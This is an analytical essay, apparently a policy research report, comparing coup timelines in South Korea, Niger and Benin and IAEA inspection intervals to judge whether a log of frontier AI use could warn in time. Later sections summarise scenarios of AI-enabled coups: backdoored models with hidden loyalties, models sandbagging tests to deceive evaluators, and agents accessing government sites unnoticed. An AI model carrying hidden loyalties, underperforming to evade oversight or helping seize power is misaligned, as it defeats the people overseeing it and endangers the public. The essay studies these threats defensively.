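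The seven-day rule is a convention that Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary, and at least one other dataset requires a month. They prefer a fixed period because the main alternative, asking whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, requires knowing what the plotters wanted. The rule works well for classifying cases like the Soviet one, in which the plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days and then lost. It is less useful for identifying when a coup becomes irreversible, which may happen within hours, once most of the army has chosen a side.

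The list also doesn't show how long governments had to respond. It gives the date of each attempt and whether it succeeded. When soldiers attacked in Niger's capital on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne added the attempt to their data that day and promised to record the outcome within a week. The fighting had lasted only hours, but the list doesn't record duration. Timings therefore have to come from individual coups, which may not be typical.

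These figures also can't show a log's greatest benefit, because a plot that exposure stops before anyone moves against the government is not counted as an attempt. Powell and Thyne exclude such plots, including an alleged one in Haiti in October 2000 for which the government arrested eight senior police officers. They do so partly because news coverage of plots is patchy and partly because governments have an incentive to invent them as an excuse for repression. Governments could abuse a frontier-access log in the same way. A president who wanted to arrest the opposition might point to an opposition politician's innocent but odd-looking session with a powerful model and call it preparation for a coup.

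Self-coups, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes more power, are also missing. Powell and Thyne removed 52 of these because nobody was trying to unseat the leader. Goldsmith (2024) compiled a separate list of 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 in *Power Grabs from the Top*. The compilers of another dataset, Colpus, wrote in Asia Times that self-coups are becoming more common and that South Korea's martial law was one. A president who attempts one already commands the army and police, and may also have privileged access to AI models through the government.

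### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol's opponents controlled the National Assembly, South Korea's single-chamber parliament. Yoon accused them of sympathising with North Korea and declared martial law late on a Tuesday evening. The times below are in Korean time and come mainly from *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) and The Independent's *A look at major events that led to ex-South Korean president's conviction*.

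| Time | Event | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December, shortly before 22:30 | Yoon declares martial law on television | 0 |
| 23:28 | The military announces a ban on political activity and controls on the media | 1 hour |
| About midnight | More than 150 lawmakers have reached parliament | 1½ hours |
| 4 December, about 01:00 | 190 lawmakers vote unanimously to lift martial law | 2½ hours |
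| Minutes later | Troops begin to leave parliament | Just over 2½ hours |
| 04:30 | Yoon's government formally lifts martial law | 6 hours |

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law but requires the president to lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly asks. The Assembly has 300 members, so the threshold was 151. The motion received 190 votes and would have passed without the 18 from Yoon's own party.

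This rule saved a lot of time because lawmakers did not have to agree on who had the authority to respond, wait for a court, or prove that Yoon's reasons were false. They needed one vote, and politicians across the country knew it. Compound's members had no comparable shortcut, and Proposal 290 would have taken nearly a week to take effect.

But the lawmakers had to get past a police cordon to enter the building, and helicopters were bringing in troops. Some lawmakers climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed for nearly 23 minutes on the way, telling viewers that soldiers would probably arrest members of parliament and asking them to come and help. Crowds gathered outside, and some people blocked an armoured vehicle until police cleared the road. Inside, according to Reuters' *Key events in South Korean ex-President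 Yoon's route from martial law*, parliamentary staff held off special forces soldiers with barricades and fire extinguishers. Many lawmakers who arrived after the troops struggled to reach the chamber.

Fire extinguishers would not have stopped special forces who were determined to get through. The soldiers scuffled with the crowd, and when an opposition spokesperson, Ahn Gwi-ryeong, grabbed one soldier's rifle, the soldier raised it at her but then backed away. Kwak Jong-geun, who led the army's special forces, later told a parliamentary panel that Yoon had ordered the military to "drag out" the lawmakers. Yoon denies giving that order. If Kwak is right, the soldiers did not carry out an order that would probably have prevented the vote. *From martial law to democratic renewal in South Korea* (Yeo and Foreman, 2026) lists the military's restraint among the reasons the country escaped a much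 worse outcome.

The soldiers' reasons for holding back are less clear. They were facing unarmed civilians in front of cameras, and they may have doubted that the order was legal. Another possible explanation, based on Singh's theory, is that they did not expect Yoon to succeed. Yoon's position as commander-in-chief should have made success look likely, but the televised address came before troops controlled parliament, so it showed only what Yoon intended to do, not that the matter was settled. The vote then gave every soldier a public sign that Yoon was losing. Troops started leaving within minutes, three and a half hours before martial law formally ended. They might also have left because the constitution supported the lawmakers, and the two explanations are difficult to separate.

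On the timing condition, the publication delay was zero because Yoon announced martial law himself. The notice delay was only minutes for many lawmakers, who set off as soon as they heard. The decision took about two and a half hours, most of it spent getting enough people into one room. Soldiers began withdrawing almost at once, though Yoon did not comply with the vote until 04:30. The response was fast enough, but a more competent plotter could have made it too slow. If troops had sealed parliament at ten o'clock, half an hour before the address, most of the 190 lawmakers would never have got in. AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) describes the attempt as poorly planned.

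### What the public missed before the broadcast

Some of Yoon's preparation was visible weeks earlier. In October 2024 North Korea complained publicly that South Korean drones had flown over its capital. Few people outside the plot could have known what the flights were for. Prosecutors charged Yoon over them only in November 2025, alleging that he had wanted to provoke North Korea and use its reaction to justify martial law. A trial court convicted him and sentenced him to 30 years in prison. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut the sentence to 23 years but agreed that he had approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

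If the drone flights count as the first illegitimate act, the lead time was about two months. Nobody used it, because the notice delay for the flights was even longer. The flights had an obvious innocent explanation, since the two Koreas often provoke each other. A frontier-access log entry showing that a president's office had used a model to plan drone routes would have been open to the same explanation. People responded to the televised declaration in minutes because its meaning was clear, but by then only hours were left.

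Stopping martial law was also much quicker than removing Yoon from power. Yoon kept the full powers of the presidency for another 11 days. A first impeachment vote failed on 7 December because most of the ruling party boycotted it, and a second suspended Yoon's powers on 14 December. Investigators tried to detain Yoon on 3 January, but the presidential security service blocked them, and they succeeded only on 15 January, 43 days after the declaration. A leader in that position with privileged access to AI models might have kept that access for at least some of that time, unless a company or a court had cut it off separately.

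The main criminal case has taken longer still. On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. According to AP, the judge found that Yoon had mobilised soldiers and police in an illegal attempt to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and hold unchecked power for a "considerable" time. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty on appeal, and the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). The 23-year term is from the separate drone case. These sentences may discourage other leaders, but they played no part in ending martial law that night.

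### Niger and Benin

Niger's coup was public from its first morning, but nobody reversed it. On 26 July 2023, members of the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum in his palace in Niamey. The presidency announced the revolt on social media and warned that the army was ready to attack the rebels. Late that night, officers from several branches of the armed forces appeared on state television and declared Bazoum's rule over.

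On 27 July the command of Niger's army announced that it supported the plotters, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the country's forces. Ghanaian officers in Singh's study gave a similar reason for their own decisions. On 28 July the commander of the presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, appeared on television as the new leader.

On 30 July the regional bloc, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), gave the plotters a week to restore Bazoum and threatened to use force if they refused. The deadline passed on 6 August, and ECOWAS never sent troops. By Powell and Thyne's rule, the coup had succeeded four days before the deadline, when the plotters had held power for seven days. More importantly, the army had taken the plotters' side three days before the ultimatum, so intervening would have meant invading a country rather than helping a loyal army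 against a mutinous guard. Mali and Burkina Faso, two neighbours under military rule, said they would treat an intervention as a war against them too.

Tchiani has since become more secure in office. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup researcher Salah Ben Hammou notes that Tchiani took the title of transitional president in 2025, effectively extending military rule until at least 2030. The government has also dissolved the political parties.

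In Benin, which borders Niger, a coup attempt that was also announced on television failed. On the morning of 7 December 2025, soldiers led by a lieutenant colonel, Pascal Tigri, said on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. But they had failed to capture Talon, and most of the army stayed loyal. The interior minister soon released a video saying that the armed forces had defeated the attempt. Benin's government asked Nigeria for help, and Nigeria sent fighter jets and then ground troops the same day. ECOWAS ordered other soldiers to deploy. That evening, Talon said on television that the situation was under control.

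| | Niger, July 2023 | Benin, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the attempt | The general commanding the presidential guard | A lieutenant colonel |
| The president | Captive from the first morning | Free throughout |
| Plotters' television announcement | Late on the first day | Morning of the first day |
| The rest of the army | Backed the plotters on the second day | Mostly stayed loyal |
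| Outside response | Ultimatum on day 5, expired on day 12, no troops | Nigerian jets and troops on day 1 |
| Outcome | Plotters still in power in late 2026 | Government back in control by evening |

Nigeria's speed in Benin was partly a result of other differences between the two coups, so speed alone may not explain why the coup there failed. Talon's ministers were still running the government and could formally invite Nigerian forces in. Bazoum was a prisoner who managed to publish an appeal for help in the *Washington Post* but had no government left to organise that help. In Benin, Nigerian troops were also reinforcing an army that was already resisting. The cases in the table also fit Singh's figures on rank, since the general in Niger succeeded and the lieutenant colonel in Benin failed. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most.

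In the minister's video, Benin's government used the plotters' own method by announcing victory while the fighting was still going on. Explosions shook Cotonou, the largest city, that afternoon. Any commander still undecided had heard two confident claims to be in charge, one of them from a government that was visibly still working. Niger's presidency had similarly threatened force on the first morning, but it could not show that the president was free, and the army command did not carry out the threat.

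A fast response with outside help will protect whoever holds power, including someone who took it by force. Such a response helped Tchiani in the coup attempt of 29 August 2026, when soldiers fought his forces around Niamey for several hours. State media said "hundreds of disaffected soldiers" had held an airbase before loyal troops retook it, according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026) reports Russia's statement that its soldiers in Niger had helped. Ben Hammou's analysis says the rebels included junior officers and frontline soldiers, the group with the lowest success rate in Singh's data.

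### How publicity affected each outcome

Lawmakers in South Korea could not have voted against martial law, and crowds could not have gathered, without knowing it had begun. Yoon announced it himself on television at 22:30, because martial law has to be declared before anyone will obey it. Somebody who seized power by quietly taking over computer systems would not need to announce anything until the work was finished. A log would be much more valuable in that case, since it might be the only early warning.

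Publicity did much less to stop the coup in Niger. People knew of the revolt on its first morning, when the army might still have crushed it, but the army did not come to Bazoum's defence. The officers' broadcast that night probably helped the plotters. It showed uniformed men from several services together, with their faces visible, so each commander could see that colleagues elsewhere had already joined. In Benin the plotters' broadcast may have hurt them, because Nigeria and the loyal parts of the army learned from it exactly what was happening before the plotters had captured the president.

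The news helped when it reached people who could still act and who expected others to act with them. News from a frontier-access log would have difficulty meeting the second condition. Suppose a few specialists find an entry suggesting that a defence minister is using an unreleased model to break into the army's communications. Even if they are right, a battalion commander who reads about it in a specialist newsletter does not know whether other commanders have seen the report or believe it. In the coordination game, that commander has little reason to move first. The warning would have to reach the army through someone with a national audience and some authority, such as a speaker of parliament or a well-known general. That would add to the notice and decision delays and give the minister time to deny the story.

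The log would have a large advantage over a news broadcast because its entries could appear before the plotters are ready. Plotters want to be seen when they look strongest. If monitors expose them weeks earlier, when they have few allies and no troops in position, officers who hear of the plot have good reason to expect it to fail. The plotters would have to give up or move before they were prepared. Stopping the coup would still depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part, and AI systems might replace some of them.

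Exposure could also backfire if it comes late. For example, log entries made public on the morning of a coup might show the interior ministry, the intelligence service and the army's headquarters all using the same restricted model for the same undisclosed project. Monitors would publish this as a warning, but a wavering colonel might take it as proof that everyone important had already joined.

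## Nuclear safeguards: inspection intervals set by the speed of cheating

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It estimates how quickly a country could turn each kind of material into bomb parts, and inspects at roughly matching intervals. South Korea's lawmakers had no such estimate when President Yoon declared martial law, and could only guess how long they had to stop it. But knowing how much time there is does not guarantee that anyone can act within it. Iran cut the time it would need to make bomb-grade uranium from a year to about a week, and North Korea tested a bomb more than a decade after inspectors had caught it cheating.

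### How the IAEA sets its intervals

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. *Conversion time* is the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition also gives *timeliness detection goals*, the target times for noticing that a significant quantity has gone missing all at once.

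These figures depend on how close the material is to being usable in a bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that bombs need, and *enrichment* raises that share. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched from 20%, though weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%. *Direct-use* material, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, can go into a bomb without further enrichment. *Irradiated* direct-use material has been inside a reactor and must first be separated from dangerously radioactive waste.

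| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-use, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Direct-use, as oxide, other compounds or scrap | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Direct-use, in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Indirect-use: uranium below 20%, or thorium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium), or 20 tonnes of thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

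Suppose inspectors visit a plant on the first of every month. On 2 March the operator, on government orders, removes oxide powder containing 8 kg of plutonium and leaves dummy containers in its place. Technicians in a secret workshop turn the powder into metal and shape it into components. This takes one to three weeks, so the components are ready between 9 and 23 March. The inspectors return on 1 April. Even if they spot the dummies that day, the components have existed for 9 to 23 days.

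The IAEA would have met its goal in this example, but too late to stop the government from making the components. In every row of the table, the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. The goal also covers only detection. In the terms of the timing condition, the publication and notice delays could use up the whole lead time before governments had begun to discuss a response.

A country would probably need more time than this, because the IAEA assumes that it has already built the workshops, practised on substitute materials, and made and tested the rest of the bomb. Conversion time also leaves out moving the material to the workshop and assembling the weapon. A country that still had to design a detonator might need many more months. The IAEA can inspect less often in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

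Inspectors check samples, so they can miss a theft. In 2001 the IAEA's sampling plans aimed for a 90% chance of detecting a given loss at the "high" level and 20% at the "low" level. The agency usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less, to limit the number of discrepancies that staff had to investigate. A 5% rate would be far too high for a frontier-access log. At a company with 1,000 privileged sessions a day, it would produce about 50 false alarms daily, and Cloudflare's experience suggests that people soon stop reading alerts that are usually wrong.

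### How Iran's breakout time fell

*Breakout time* is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) traces official US estimates of Iran's breakout time. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and allowed it to keep no more than 300 kg of a uranium compound enriched to 3.67%. Under these limits, breakout would have taken at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA found that Iran was exceeding the limits. In March 2022, a State Department official estimated breakout time at as little as one week. In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week".

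The time fell so steeply because most of the work of enrichment is done at low concentrations. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235, and enrichment removes them. About 26 of those 140 remain at 3.67% enrichment, four at 20%, and fewer than one at 60%. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60%, so it had already done nearly all the sorting needed to reach 90%. Its stock of about 440 kg at 60% contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities.

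The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* calculated that the Fordow plant alone could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for seven bombs in three weeks. If inspectors had come only once a month, Iran could have finished between two visits. US and IAEA officials had nevertheless said they were confident they would detect a breakout.

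A bomb needs more than uranium, so the estimates for a complete weapon changed much less. Of those in the table, the ones for the period around the June 2025 strikes come from sources quoted in the Miami Herald, and the rest come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Period | Uranium for one bomb | Complete bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 agreement in force | At least 1 year | About 1 year |
| Spring 2022 | As little as 1 week | About 1 year |
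| Just before the June 2025 strikes | Probably less than 1 week | 3–6 months |
| After the June 2025 strikes | Unclear | 9 months to 1 year |

Breakout time still mattered because the IAEA's inspectors monitor nuclear material and might see little of the work on detonators and bomb design. Similarly, a frontier-access log would miss a plotter's talks with generals. Breakout time is also based on the assumption that Iran would use its declared plants, but the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

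Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on President Obama's National Security Council, wrote that the original one-year figure was chosen to leave enough time to organise an international response. The agreement therefore both lengthened the lead time and provided for closer inspection. An AI company might similarly cap how much computing power any one insider can use in a day. This would slow a plot that needed thousands of agents, but it would do less against a plot that needed only one good hacking tool.

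Lead time is hard to restore once an offender has learned to work faster. State Department officials said breakout would have taken less than a year even if Iran had returned to the agreement's limits, because its engineers had gained experience with better centrifuges.

### Inspection after the June 2025 strikes

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined the attack. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors that month. By November 2026 the agency still had not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

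The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the IAEA could no longer check on the 440 kg of uranium. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the country's enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, believes the uranium is still in Iran. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that another war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought new strikes on nuclear sites.

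A return to inspection looked possible in June 2026, after the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran's government said this would happen only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). Five months later, the inspectors had still not gone. Murphy reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

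Uranium enriched to 60% is direct-use material, and the standard goal is to detect a loss of such material within a month. By that date inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stock for more than 17 months. If Iran had moved some of the stock in July 2025, the IAEA might still not know.

The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists refusal of access as a possible sign of cheating. Iran says inspections were interrupted because it was attacked. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran would confuse cause and effect and hold the victim responsible (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained and accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran could have a genuine security concern and also be hiding something.

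An AI company might have an equally plausible reason for suspending a frontier-access log, such as a cyberattack or a request from the military. Readers would see at once that the entries had stopped but might spend months arguing about why.

### Iklé's question

The IAEA expects its inspections to deter cheating "through the risk of early detection", and expects better detection to deter more strongly. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, questioned this reasoning in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". His central point, which he had already made in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), was that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains from cheating.

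*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the 1961 article and tests it against later cases. Iklé thought a government would cheat, even with inspectors watching, if it believed it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response. He considered world opinion a weak threat because people forget quickly. Sanctions might deter a cautious government but not a reckless one, and the injured country might drop them to protect some other policy. The injured country could also resume whatever the treaty had banned, but that would only restore the previous balance, so a government that expected no worse response would have little to lose by cheating.

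Iklé therefore thought the injured countries had to threaten to go further, for example by building up their own forces beyond the earlier level. This would be expensive and would risk an arms race, so a potential cheat might doubt they would do it. The decision delay depends partly on willingness to accept such expense and risk. When DigiCert's customers objected to losing their certificates, the company postponed revocation even though the rules were clear.

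North Korea's case suggests that early detection is not always enough. In the early 1990s IAEA inspectors found evidence that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans it from having nuclear weapons. China opposed sanctions, and neither China nor Russia would support a war. In 1994 the United States negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its known plutonium programme in return for energy aid. By 1998 there were allegations of new weapons work, but the deal survived, Roberts writes, mainly because nobody had a better alternative. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

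The notice delay was short enough in North Korea's case. Governments had about 13 years between the first crisis and the nuclear test, far longer than any plausible warning of a coup, but they did not prevent the bomb. They lacked a response that was both strong enough to work and acceptable to all the countries whose support they needed. Roberts adds that countries far from a violator have little reason to take part. Middle Eastern governments showed limited interest in North Korea, as did East Asian governments in Iraq.

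Early detection still helped by giving the United States time to threaten sanctions and negotiate. Robert Gallucci, the chief US negotiator, credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's decisions. The freeze held back plutonium production at the known sites for about eight years. If inspectors had found the plutonium only after North Korea had built several bombs, a freeze would have been much less useful and an attack far more dangerous. Wolfsthal explains the one-year target for Iran in a similar way. With a year's warning, governments can negotiate, build a coalition and prepare for war if the talks fail, but with only a week they may have to choose between attacking and doing nothing.

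In 2001, Roberts counted Iraq as another failure because the United Nations Security Council had divided over how to enforce Iraq's disarmament. But after the 2003 invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The inspections and sanctions of the 1990s had apparently achieved more than outsiders could see at the time, so Roberts's pessimism about enforcement fits North Korea better than Iraq.

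When warning time is very short, governments may also act before they detect anything. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the June 2025 strikes on Iran, he said the country could produce nuclear weapons "in a very short time". According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, neither US nor Israeli intelligence had suggested a significant shift in Iran's thinking about building them. If officials believe that an AI-assisted coup could succeed in an afternoon, they might likewise arrest people because of one odd log entry, and some of those people would be innocent.

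### Why there is no conversion time for a coup

The IAEA can set deadlines because a bomb needs several kilograms of particular metals, and chemists know how long it takes to purify and shape them. Nobody can name a significant quantity of AI use. One session might be enough to find the flaw that opens a defence ministry's network, while a million sessions might produce nothing useful to a plotter. Inspectors can also detect missing plutonium by weighing and counting, but they could not detect stolen model weights this way because copying them leaves the original in place.

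The IAEA's conversion times were the same in 2022 as in 2001. Similar estimates for AI could be out of date within months, because each new model may do the same work faster.

Even nuclear estimates become uncertain when they depend on skill and organisation. In April 2022 a State Department official estimated that Iran would need about a year for the steps other than making the uranium. Eleven months later the top US military officer, Mark Milley, told Congress that Iran could produce a weapon in "several months", without explaining his assumptions. Fortune (2025) reported an early US intelligence finding that the June strikes had set Iran back only a few months, while President Trump claimed total destruction. The lead time of a coup depends almost entirely on such factors, including how many officers will join and how quickly officials will obey.

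The designers of a frontier-access log could still borrow the IAEA's practice of watching the most dangerous material most closely. They might publish entries for a hacking model without safeguards within minutes, and entries for an ordinary unreleased chatbot within a day. They could also assume, as the IAEA does, that preparations are already complete, so that the plotter has allies and a plan and lacks only the AI's help. They could then decide which uses to publish first, but they still wouldn't know whether publishing within minutes is fast enough.

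The cases also differ in how much power the offender has over the response. Iran can keep inspectors out of its own sites, but it does not control the 35 countries on the IAEA's board, the Security Council or the Israeli air force. A sitting leader who attempts a coup may control the police, the prosecutors and the regulator that receives the log's warnings. The closest nuclear equivalent would be a permanent member of the Security Council that cheated, since it could veto any Council action against itself. Roberts notes that Russia and China were less able to lead on enforcement because of doubts about their own compliance with arms treaties.

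Foreign governments could respond to a coup even if the leader controlled every institution at home. But they would face the problem Roberts describes, since a power grab in one country may not seem to threaten the others. They would also lack an agreed inspector. When the IAEA reports a problem, its member states start from the same findings, though they may dispute what to do. A foreign ministry that found a suspicious log entry would first have to persuade other governments that the entry mattered, while the accused leader told them it recorded routine defence work.

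## How fast an AI-assisted seizure of power could be

Nobody can give a coup a conversion time like the IAEA's figure for plutonium, but published scenarios of AI-assisted coups suggest which steps would take months and which would take hours. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three routes. A leader could staff the army and government with AI systems that obey only that leader, plant a hidden loyalty in AI systems that other people rely on, or keep sole use of AI with dangerous abilities. Every route requires AI that outperforms top human experts, and in April 2025 Forethought considered existing systems too limited to help a coup much. But by June 2026, AI systems could find weaknesses in a huge range of important software, according to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026).

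### Preparation, decisive act and log entries

A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems would no longer need people who might refuse an order. The preparation would be slow and largely public. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads the armed forces to buy robots in a hurry, and nobody settles whether the robots should follow the law or the head of state when the two conflict. In another, a popular president openly demands that government AI systems put presidential directives first. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

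In either case the decisive act is an order, which takes minutes to give. A frontier-access log would record little of the preparation, which consists mostly of contracts, budgets and legal arguments. Much of that preparation might also be lawful. If so, the first illegitimate act is the order, and the lead time is only the time the machines take to carry it out.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while advancing somebody else's interests. Forethought imagines the head of a government AI project who has replaced the human researchers with AI systems and tells them to build a hidden loyalty into every later model. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until the armed forces are using drones, tanks and communication networks that will obey the project head. Although the preparation could take years, the seizure itself could take an afternoon. When the president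 escalates a foreign conflict, the project head has combat robots surround the White House.

A log would be most useful at the start of this plot, when somebody with privileged access has to set up the training that produces the first disloyal model. If the log covered training as well as conversations, it would show who did this and when. AI systems carry out most of the later steps, so a record of human use would have few entries after that.

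Exclusive access would leave the most log entries, because the plotter has to keep using the model. A president might use a restricted hacking model to look for flaws in the army's automated weapons, then disable some and take command of the rest in a single attack. A group of officers might break into an AI adviser that most of the army relies on and have it tell every commander at once that the coup already has the army's support. Plotters in earlier coups used television for this. The head of a company with robot factories might order them to build thousands of small armed drones. The searching, designing and planning could take days or months, and the log would show a senior person making heavy use of a dangerous model. But Forethought expects senior people to demand unmonitored access, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and thinks employees would find it hard to stop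 them.

Power could also become concentrated without any decisive act. In an interview with Qureshi for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how a handful of people could come to control important political decisions without a coup. The timing condition is hard to apply here because no date marks the point of no return.

### Why AI could shorten both stages

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person, each working about five times as many hours. Each copy might also do a month's thinking in a day, or even a year's. Suppose a plot needs 1,800 days of research, or six months' work for ten people. A thousand copies that each did a month's thinking in a day would finish it in about an hour and a half, if the work divided perfectly.

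Most work can't be divided perfectly, because some steps have to wait for others. Physical steps are slower still, since factories have to build the drones and somebody has to install the software in the weapons. Forethought expects robots to speed up manufacturing too, but acknowledges that the robots would need to improve a great deal first.

The decisive act could also become quicker. Plotters who rely on human battalions have to win over the officers and move the troops, whereas a plotter with military AI could send one order to thousands of machines at once. The machines need not make up the whole army, since Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

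AI would also reduce the number of accomplices needed, any of whom might refuse to help or tell someone about the plot. Suppose, for illustration, that each accomplice has an independent 2% chance of exposing the plot each month. With 50 accomplices, the chance that it stays secret for six months is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. With three accomplices, it is about 70%. Real accomplices influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but a small plot is clearly much easier to keep secret.

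These changes affect both sides of the timing condition. Faster preparation shortens the lead time. Having fewer accomplices lengthens the notice delay, because fewer people could tip off a prosecutor or a journalist. A log might then be the only source of warning. The decision delay would stay much the same if parliaments and courts kept working as they do now. Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries to "work at human speeds" will carry over to AI.

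The fastest scenarios depend on an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one more quickly. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson put the chance of one within five years at perhaps 50%. Cotra explains how it could give one company exclusive access to the most capable AI without any conspiracy. The leading companies have been within a few months of each other in ability. If AI research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The leading company could keep its best AI for internal use and develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

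### Estimates for the main routes

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an article for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Somebody who thought there was only an even chance of both would put the risk from these routes at about 12%.

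More than half of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total.

The author combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the resulting ranges are wide. Splitting a judgement into smaller ones can expose inconsistencies but adds no new evidence, so the ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages.

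According to nonplus, the figure for company leaders is low mainly because governments can notice when one of their own companies is gaining too much power and stop it. A government could hardly miss a company earning trillions of dollars and building robot factories, as in one of Forethought's scenarios. It might more easily miss what the company's models can do. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

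Recent experience is also less reassuring about individual acts than about a company's overall growth. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The access occurred in the middle of the year, and OpenAI had not noticed it. On 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen notes that it gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose sanctions, so a government that wanted to stop a company would have to use other powers.

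The ranking weakens the case for a frontier-access log. An autocrat has little reason to publish one. An elected leader allied with an AI company might control both the people who keep the log and the officials who would have to respond to it. A log would be most useful against a company acting alone, when the government still has the power and a strong motive to intervene. A commenter on Cotra's article thought it more likely that governments would partly or fully take over AI companies, which would shift more of the risk back to heads of government.

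### Steckler's case that armies are hard to seize

Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that seizing military power is much harder than people who worry about AI tend to assume. Steckler is responding to the idea that AI systems acting on their own could overthrow a government. To do so, the systems would have to take over an army's existing weapons, build their own, or persuade or frighten the army into not fighting.

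Taking over existing weapons would be difficult because people operate most of them and few are connected to the internet. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Steckler's company had roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones and other equipment. Steckler says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of today's "AI-enabled" drones still have human pilots, and people have to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

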